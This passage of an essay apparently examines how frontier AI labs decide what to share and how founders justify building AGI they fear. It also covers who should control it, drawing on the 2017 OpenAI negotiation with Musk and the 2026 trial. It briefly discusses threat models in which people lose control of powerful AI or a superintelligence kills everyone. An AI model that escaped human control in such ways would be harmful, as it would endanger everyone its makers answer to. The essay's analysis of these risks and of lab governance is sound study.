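A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He may have been planning to share less because he thought he was close, but he gave investors another reason on a call the same day. He said that some models had become too large for most people to use, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes both explanations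 and his insistence that his thinking had not particularly changed.

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights and at first offered other companies only a private preview. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even less open than rivals' paid models, though Meta hoped to open later versions. In August, Meta released a new open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and adapt. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg's renewed case for openness. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he asked for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones.

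In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more capable Muse Wonder closed (界面新闻, *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源*, 2026, in Chinese). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin. He wrote that without it and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

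As its models improved, Meta opened a strong model to compete with China and kept its best one to itself, which is what a company would do to win developers without giving up its main advantage. If the approach of superintelligence had been the main reason for Meta's caution in 2025, the company should have become more closed instead.

### Openness with high ambitions, and secrecy without a product

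A lab can aim to build AGI and still share its work, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and might be two, five or ten years away. He also said that DeepSeek would not become closed, because secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing so fast. In January 2025 the company released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model, but not the training data.

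DeepSeek, however, was trying to catch up with American labs, and openness brought it users, recruits and attention. DeepSeek is a counterexample to the idea that ambition alone leads to secrecy, but its case doesn't show what a lab would do if it thought it had a large lead.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, doubts that any one group will build human-level AI alone. He expects it to come gradually, from many groups using one another's ideas, and has long favoured open research. If he is right, a lab that stops sharing loses other people's help and protects little. His views and behaviour fit the idea that people share more when they think their own odds are low, but his openness may also come from his long academic career, since universities reward publication.

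Unlike DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence had revealed almost nothing about its methods by November 2025, almost a year and a half after Sutskever co-founded it. It also had no product on the market. That month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had ideas about what current AI was missing but could not discuss them. The company's secrecy fits his 2016 statement that sharing less would make sense nearer to AGI. But investors had valued it at $32 billion largely for its team and ideas, which gives it a commercial reason to be secretive too. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it has a breakthrough to protect.

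### Money, theft and the law

Several motives can lead a lab to keep quiet, but they should lead it to do so at different times and about different things.

| Reason for secrecy | When labs should share less | What they should hold back | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near and dangerous | As they come to expect AGI sooner, even without a product | Methods and weights | Should share more |
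| AGI is near and they could be first | As they come to expect AGI sooner, if they think they lead | Anything that helps rivals catch up | Should share, unless rivals could use them to advance |
| Research has commercial value | When it begins to earn money or rivals profit from it | Methods, and results that make products look bad | Should withhold damaging ones |
| Fear of theft | After leaks or hacking | Weights, code and security details | Should share most |
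| Legal risk | After lawsuits or new rules | Mainly training data | Depends on the law |

Commercial value best explains when the largest changes happened. OpenAI stopped describing its main models in detail after ChatGPT became a success, and Google tightened its rules after others profited from its research. But commercial value cannot explain every case. Sutskever wrote his email years before OpenAI had a product, and MIRI never planned to sell one. OpenAI also withheld GPT-2 before it sold access to any model, though it set up a for-profit arm the following month, so commercial plans may have had some influence.

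Labs' record on sharing safety findings is more mixed. As its Charter would suggest, OpenAI published an account of GPT-4's risks alongside the report in which it withheld how it had built the model. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, Google DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. They also said it had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Someone close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected companies time to fix the flaws first. If the researchers are right, safety cannot be the only reason for holding back research, because warnings about flaws are among the things a safety-minded lab should most want to share.

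Fear of theft explains less of the secrecy. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA online in early 2023, Meta released its successor a few months later for almost anyone to download. Fear of theft is also a good reason to guard a model's weights, but not to hide its weak results.

Legal risk may explain some of OpenAI's silence about its training data. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators when GPT-4 appeared. When Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal risk was one reason, he replied that training data was technology, and that the company kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material. Copyright law cannot explain why the company also hid the number of parameters, because that number would not reveal whose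 work it had copied.

European rules may also affect which models companies release openly. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, so a company gets less legal benefit from opening its strongest model than from opening a weaker one.

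Believing that AGI is near probably makes some researchers more willing to keep secrets, but the biggest changes in what large companies share were more closely tied to money and competition. The belief can also strengthen the commercial motive, because a founder who expects AGI to be worth trillions will see more value in each unpublished idea.

### What outsiders lose

When GPT-4 appeared, Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that people needed to know the model's training data to judge where it would fail. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, asked how researchers outside OpenAI could suggest fixes when something went wrong. Sutskever agreed that more outside study would teach people more about the models, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this reason.

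If labs hide their best work, their rivals lose information too. Each lab is then more likely to misjudge how it ranks against its rivals, as Moore and Healy's participants did, and less able to check that the others are keeping to an agreed slowdown, as in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model.

A lab can reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons to withhold details, but that companies should not make these decisions alone and that independent bodies should help decide which models to release. Giving inspectors confidential access would do little to help competitors,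 but it would also achieve little if the lab could choose the inspectors and decide what they saw.

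## How do people who fear AGI justify building it themselves?

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, a plan that became OpenAI. The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the researchers could earn as much as people at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

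Altman had already said that the technology frightened him. In a February 2015 blog post, quoted in journalist Garrison Lovely's Obsolete Newsletter, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he was setting up OpenAI, he said publicly that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

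Sceptics suspect that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful or to put off regulation. Lovely points out that if fear were good for business, the heads of the biggest technology companies would be spreading it too, but in late 2024 most of them dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Altman also sounded less worried as OpenAI grew, and said in November 2023 that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. Lovely guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015. The email to Musk doesn't prove this, because Musk shared the fear and Altman wanted his help.

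### Replaceable and pivotal at once

Altman's case for building something he feared depends on two claims. The first is that Google or someone else will build AGI if he doesn't, and the second is that AGI would turn out better if he built it than if Google did. The case needs both claims because if he could prevent AGI by staying out, that would be the safest thing to do, and if Google would be just as careful, he would achieve nothing by joining in.

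Anthropic's founders have made the same case at greater length. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that they expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and were not confident that it would go well. It also concedes that almost everyone who has predicted such an impact for their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, calls the company's decision to develop a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

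Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the fullest defence of the idea that one company's involvement can change how AGI turns out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on what developers do and isn't fixed. Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He concludes that a careful company could leave the world safer than it would be without that company.

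Amodei also says that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". If it is infeasible, others would build AI without him. But he would want somebody to build it even if the whole world could agree to stop, because he also hopes it will do good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that this is personal for him because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

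The feared rival has also changed. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google, whereas Amodei warns in his September essay that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". That is a reason for democracies to have capable AI companies, but a weaker reason for any one company to exist, since OpenAI or Google could keep China from being first without Anthropic's help.

### When the bet pays off

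A simple formula, offered as an illustration, shows what the argument requires. Let p be a team's own odds of being first, d_own the probability of disaster if it is first, and d_other the probability of disaster if a rival is. If the team stays out, the risk is d_other. If it joins, the risk is

p × d_own + (1 − p) × d_other + r,

where r is the risk that one more competitor adds, for example by making everyone hurry. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

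p × (d_other − d_own) > r.

Two founders who agree about their rivals and about the added risk can reach opposite conclusions:

| | Modest founder | Confident founder |
|---|---|---|
| Own odds, p | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Risk if a rival is first, d_other | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Risk if own team is first, d_own | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gain from joining, p × (d_other − d_own) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Risk added by one more competitor, r | 0.03 | 0.03 |
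| Decision | Stay out | Join |

Suppose a founder believes the confident founder's figures, but the modest founder's are correct. The founder then overrates the team's odds by a factor of 2.5 and its advantage in care by a factor of two. These errors multiply, so the gain looks five times as large as it is. The founder expects to cut the risk of disaster by seven percentage points but instead raises it by one.

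Nobody has measured r, the risk added by each extra team. In a worked example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk by about 11 percentage points per extra team. That would cancel even the confident founder's gain. But extra teams can also lower the risk in that model, so r could be negative.

A new lab might also make its rivals safer. Amodei hopes to do this through a "Race to the Top", in which a company sets an example that others have to match, rather than rushing to build safe AI before someone builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If the modest founder's example lowered the risk from rivals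 by two percentage points, the gain would rise by 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.016, to 0.036, which would be just enough to justify joining.

The evidence that Anthropic's example has improved safety practices at rival labs is mostly Amodei's own account. *Two Anthropics*, an analysis of the company updated in August 2026, objects that rivals may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they faced the same pressure from regulators. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous post that calls the strategy deeply flawed, nevertheless accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei himself acknowledges that a company's example carries the most weight when it is in the lead, but that a leading company also speeds up the field.

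### Experiments on being replaceable

Believing that their own choice makes little difference can change what people are willing to do. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered participants money to agree to the killing of a mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member agreed, eight mice died. A significantly larger share of people agreed in the groups. A second experiment, which used a charity instead of mice, showed the same pattern, and the effect grew when participants repeated it. Participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would matter were a main reason for the results.

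Someone who reasoned carefully would not always feel less responsible in the group, because a small chance of preventing a large harm can matter more than the certainty of preventing a small one. If each of the other seven has a 20% chance of agreeing, a refusal has a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of saving eight mice. That is 1.7 mice on average, more than the one mouse a person deciding alone could save. If each has a 40% chance of agreeing, the average falls to 0.2.

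*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested the replacement excuse, the argument that an act does no harm because someone else would have done it anyway. Participants were more willing to act selfishly if someone else would get the chance when they declined, but only when no social norm marked the action as immoral.

AI researchers have no shared norm against building AGI, so this result suggests the excuse would work on many of them. It should work less well for conduct the field condemns, such as releasing a model without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4. A norm against working on frontier systems might therefore change what people do even if each person were just as replaceable as before.

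Both experiments are more relevant to employees than to founders. An employee at a large lab has thousands of colleagues and can easily feel that someone else would do the work, while a founder who thinks only their team can be trusted with AGI feels unusually important. The participants also gained only money from the harmful choice, and could not claim that they would kill mice more humanely than someone else would. No experiment seems to have tested the case that matters here, where people think both that a harmful act is inevitable and that they would do it better than others.

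### Who is the careful one?

OpenAI's founders were confident that they were morally better than DeepMind, their main rival, before OpenAI had done any research that could be compared with DeepMind's for safety. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman expected DeepMind to try to lure away the new staff with large offers. He told Musk that people were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind lacked "do the right thing". A few hours later, Musk assured the staff that "we have right on our side".

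Researchers in general tend to think well of their own ethics. *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024) reports a survey of about 11,000 researchers in Sweden. About 44% rated themselves better than others in their field at following good research practice, 55% about the same, and about 1% worse. They also tended to rate their own field above others. The survey did not check anyone's conduct, so it cannot show which of them were wrong. But researchers who are better than their peers should not outnumber those who are worse by 44 to one, unless a few behave very badly and almost everyone else is being compared with them.

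Moore and Healy's work on quizzes may explain this. People rank themselves too high on tasks they find easy and too low on tasks they find hard. Following good research practice probably feels easy to most researchers, who know their own intentions and see little of what others do. Building AGI feels hard, so the same person might underrate their odds of being first while overrating their care. In the formula, halving p and doubling the difference in care would leave the gain unchanged. These errors are less likely to offset each other in founders, because people who underrate their odds tend not to start labs.

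Good intentions may also be far from enough to control a powerful AI system. A founder who judges rivals by their motives could correctly conclude that they care less about safety, yet misjudge how much less safe their systems would be.

The argument may give people a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes this at Anthropic, where he worked for almost two years and led a research infrastructure team. He believes the company began with a sincere premise and that its staff are altruistic. But because it justifies advancing frontier AI by its distrust of other labs, he worries that it has an incentive to see their intentions pessimistically. "The more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors", he writes, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. Thinking better of other labs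 also made him less comfortable with his own work.

In the formula, this is an incentive to keep d_other high. If the modest founder decided that rivals' AGI would carry a 20% risk rather than a 30% risk, the gain from joining would fall to zero.

Zarkesh also says that the belief makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. This can be true even for a founder who cares only about lowering the world's risk. Suppose the modest founder can raise the team's odds from 20% to 30% by skipping some tests, but this increases the risk from its own AGI from 20% to 22%. The gain from taking part rises from 0.020 to 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.22), or 0.024, so on these figures skipping the tests lowers the world's risk. But the lab's rivals can make the same calculation about themselves, and if they do, every lab's risk rises while nobody's odds improve.

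As evidence of this, Zarkesh cites changes in Anthropic's strategy. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Commercial pressure could explain each step equally well. Zarkesh is also only one former employee, and because he resigned, he has reason to believe that leaving was right. He does credit Anthropic with costly decisions in favour of caution, such as delaying its next large training run.

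### Could anyone stop it?

Altman's email gave no argument for the claim that nobody could stop AI. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, challenges that claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided, including nuclear power and human cloning, and notes that biologists in the 1970s organised a moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. These cases show that people can sometimes hold back a technology despite competition. They are weaker evidence that people could slow AI, because it has attracted far more companies than human cloning did and could make them far more money.

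Grace's 2023 essay for *Time*, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, criticizes the reasoning more directly. She imagines a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might also sprint. The runner may be right about Bob, but his running gives Bob a reason to run too, which is part of what r represents in the formula.

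The media scholar Dave Karpf also disputes that AI's future is settled. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation can change where that is. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point in September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

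The builders have partly moved away from the claim that nothing can be done. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". By September, Amodei was proposing that companies slow down together and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. In 2015, Altman had thought that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI, but he told the same meeting of the Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us."

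Neither man has contradicted himself outright, since slowing down is different from stopping. Amodei explains his change of view by arguing that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, whereas an extra year or two now would be very useful. But if labs can agree to slow down, they are less replaceable than the original argument assumed, because a frontier lab that offers to hold back could change what the others do.

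It is still difficult for companies to agree to restrain themselves. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks that the technical means of managing the pace of AI development could be built, but that political will is missing and companies that agreed to restraint could face antitrust claims. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic may find agreement unusually hard, because any workable agreement would require some trust that rivals are following its spirit, and Anthropic exists because it distrusts them.

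### Better than the others, but good enough?

Even the most careful lab can be too dangerous. MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the goals its makers intend. They expect any such system built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, however good its makers' intentions. On this view, d_own is almost as high as d_other. If the risk is 99% from a rival's system and 95% from one's own, even a 50% chance of being first lowers the overall risk by only two percentage points.

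Pessimism about superintelligence does not by itself show that joining the race to build it makes matters worse. If a rival is bound to build it and the risk of disaster is already 99%, one more competitor can add at most one percentage point. The case against joining depends on whether the world could stop everyone, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for an international ban. If a ban is possible, a safety-minded lab could do harm by making the work look respectable or by giving governments the impression that someone is already handling the problem.

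Amodei replies that building AI safely is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as possibly the best of the alternatives but still inadequate. He thinks its approach could work if safety mainly requires competence and good intentions, but the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

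A careful lab also needs time to work on safety. According to CA23, Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to pause and do that work. The post predicts that the lead will be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have to launch almost as hastily as its rival, and much of the difference between d_own and d_other would disappear.

### Bengio's call to leave

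On 8 October 2026 Bengio addressed the argument to employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that each American company believes it must get there before the others and claims that it alone would deploy AI morally. "I reject these arguments", he wrote. He thinks that neither the United States, nor China, nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

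Bengio admitted that he had deceived himself for years. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT. Unlike Altman, who claimed that he would handle the danger better, Bengio had played it down, but his excuse also allowed him to continue.

He did not condemn those who stay, and acknowledged that people inside the labs have far more information and resources to improve things. But he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

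The disagreement is partly about how safety work affects a lab's speed. Suppose a lab has a 25% chance of being first, and one safety researcher's work lowers the risk from its AGI by a tenth of a percentage point. Staying lowers the overall risk by 0.25 × 0.001, or one in 4,000. If a replacement would do the work 90% as well, the researcher's own contribution is only one in 40,000. And if the work also helps the lab release models sooner, the risk added by moving faster could outweigh either reduction.

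Benton says many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He resigned to join METR, which independently evaluates AI systems. Evan Hubinger, his former manager at Anthropic, stayed, although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Both men take the danger seriously, so fear alone does not determine whether a researcher leaves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that other key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning.

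If only people who put safety first answer Bengio's call to leave, the labs that employ most of them will lose the most staff, and the difference between careful and careless labs will shrink. But Amodei's own account of the Race to the Top implies that companies change their behaviour when recruits turn them down on principle. If so, people who resign and say why should have the same effect.

Bengio also has a stake in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join efforts like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. He writes that he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, and that LawZero can follow a more certain path because it has no shareholders. OpenAI's founders also thought that a non-profit would be safer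 than a company. LawZero's case is different because it is not trying to beat the frontier labs to AGI, but Bengio still has to trust his own judgement that his team is the careful one.

### Money and the pull of discovery

The argument that "it's better if we do it" can be sincere without being the reason someone builds AI. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, had recently become profitable and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A founder in that position would find the argument convenient whether or not it was true. People who act against their financial interest give better evidence that the argument affects what they do. Zarkesh gave up his job partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, so the argument seems to have been one reason he had stayed.

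Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, gave a simpler reason. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported that Hinton, then working part-time at Google, had said in a conversation that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The phrase recalls Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

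A person with this motive does not need to think that a rival would do worse, or even that AGI is inevitable. As long as the work stayed interesting, neither better evidence about other labs nor lower odds of being first would change their mind. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Eight years earlier, he had given a different reason for doing the work.

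## Does the belief lead founders to want control for themselves?

A founder who thinks nobody else would handle AGI safely has a reason to want the final say over it, and co-founders who share the founder's hopes of building it have a reason to refuse. This conflict arose at OpenAI in 2017, when Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiated over who would run a company they thought might build AGI.

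They had meant from the start to share control among a small group. In June 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, including him and Musk. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

### The negotiation of 2017

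By July 2017 the founders' main problem was money. Sutskever told Musk that the hardware for AGI would probably cost less than $10 billion, far more than OpenAI could expect from donors. He wrote that with enough funding, OpenAI would have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions" in which AGI came into being. Sutskever, Brockman and Musk soon agreed that a charity might no longer be the right structure, and after OpenAI's *Dota 2* victory in August they began to discuss the terms for forming a company.

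Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, sent him Brockman and Sutskever's concerns on 28 August. She thought they would let him have nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. But they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

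The talks went on anyway, and in early September Zilis told Brockman that Musk seemed unwilling to compromise on owning 50% to 60% of the shares. On 13 September Musk set out his plan for the board in an email that OpenAI later published. He would choose four directors and the other founders would hold three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he added that "this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to about 12 people, or 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum. He thought that if every outsider the founders had invited opposed them, the founders should probably lose.

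Musk's rules did not guarantee that outcome. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two people on a board of seven could keep a newcomer out. Musk's four directors could have preserved his majority indefinitely. He may never have meant to use the rule that way, and the other directors could also have used it to block his candidates. But his co-founders had to judge what the rules allowed as well as what he intended.

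### The letter of 20 September

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, to become the new OpenAI. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had wrongly kept several important concerns to themselves for fear of harming the relationship. They still thought joining forces with Musk gave them the best chance of success, and they were willing to give up shares and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world, because success had "seemed so hubristic" that they had not seriously considered its implications.

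Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected him to keep control as the company made progress, whatever he intended now. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on course for AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind, but thought it was a bad idea to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

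They were suspicious of Altman too. They wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return within two or three years keep them from pressing Musk about control. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

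That comparison is unusually direct evidence. Two founders wrote privately, at the time, that they had been careless about who would hold power because they hadn't seriously considered that they might succeed. They probably overstated the change, since they had already objected to absolute control in August. The letter was also part of a negotiation with Musk, whose terms would have given him much more power than them.

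Musk answered nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told Brockman and Sutskever either to leave and do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. Two days later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and was taking ten days away to think.

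### What the founders said in court

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued it in 2024, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Ruwitch (2026) summarises the case in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission and enriched themselves with Microsoft's help. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company when he expected to control it, and now wanted to damage a competitor.

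*Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that he at first wanted a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but that new shareholders would have diluted both. He gave the example of Tesla, where he once held a majority and now owns about 15%. OpenAI said he never gave any assurance that he would give up his board majority. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman says Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days.

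Altman also recalled that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman told the court that Musk had "wanted 90 percent" of OpenAI, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026). But Zilis put the figure at 50% to 60% in a message from the time, so either Musk had come down from an earlier demand or Altman misremembered.

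Brockman testified that the founders argued about shares but could not resolve the issue of control. He recalled, Piedmont Exedra reports, that Musk did not want Hassabis to be the "Dictator of AGI", and that he felt the same about Musk. Musk had also said that he wanted a larger stake to help pay for a colony on Mars. Brockman said that at a meeting in August 2017, Musk became so angry at the others' refusal that he stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but told the court that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

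All three of Musk's former partners had reasons to remember him as power-hungry. Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Sutskever estimated that his own stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. But their account of what Musk asked for mostly matches his emails. They and Musk mainly disagree about whether he would have given up control, which no document can settle.

### Brockman's journal

Some of the most revealing evidence against OpenAI's founders came from a journal in which Brockman tried to work out what he thought. During the negotiation he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes him as writing in the same entry that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon". Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Local News Matters reports that Musk's lawyer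 got him to agree that his stake was now worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it.

Musk's lawyers also quoted notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), arguing that Brockman was deciding whether to promise Musk that he would stay with the non-profit, and never did because he thought the promise might turn out to be a lie. Brockman also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" by converting it without Musk. The longer extracts do read more like worry about deceiving a partner than a plan to do so, but in the same notes Brockman admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out".

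Zilis had told Brockman that Musk would not put his personal fortune into OpenAI, because he was not going to give up on Mars. In his journal, Brockman asked why not, if Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything. Perhaps Musk was less sure about AGI than he sounded. Or he might have believed in it but doubted that OpenAI could build it, which is what he wrote at the end of January 2018.

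On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed the charity. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly himself by trying to hire its staff for a rival project. The verdict therefore does not support either side's account of 2017.

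### Trusting one's own judgement

Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when the right answer was not obvious to other people. Such confidence would make anyone want sole control, and it can lead to more mistakes if it is misplaced. Suppose each member of a five-person board judges a hard question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of the board will then be right 94% of the time. A founder who is also right 80% of the time would make more than three times as many mistakes by deciding alone. But if he thinks he is right 97% of the time, he will see the board as a source of error. The board's advantage also shrinks if its members defer to the founder or all think as he does, which is likely if he chose them.

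Having power may increase this confidence. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), by the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky, reports five studies in which people who felt more powerful, or whom the researchers had prompted to think about power, tended to see less danger in risks or to take more of them. Optimism about the risks appeared to explain the riskier behaviour.

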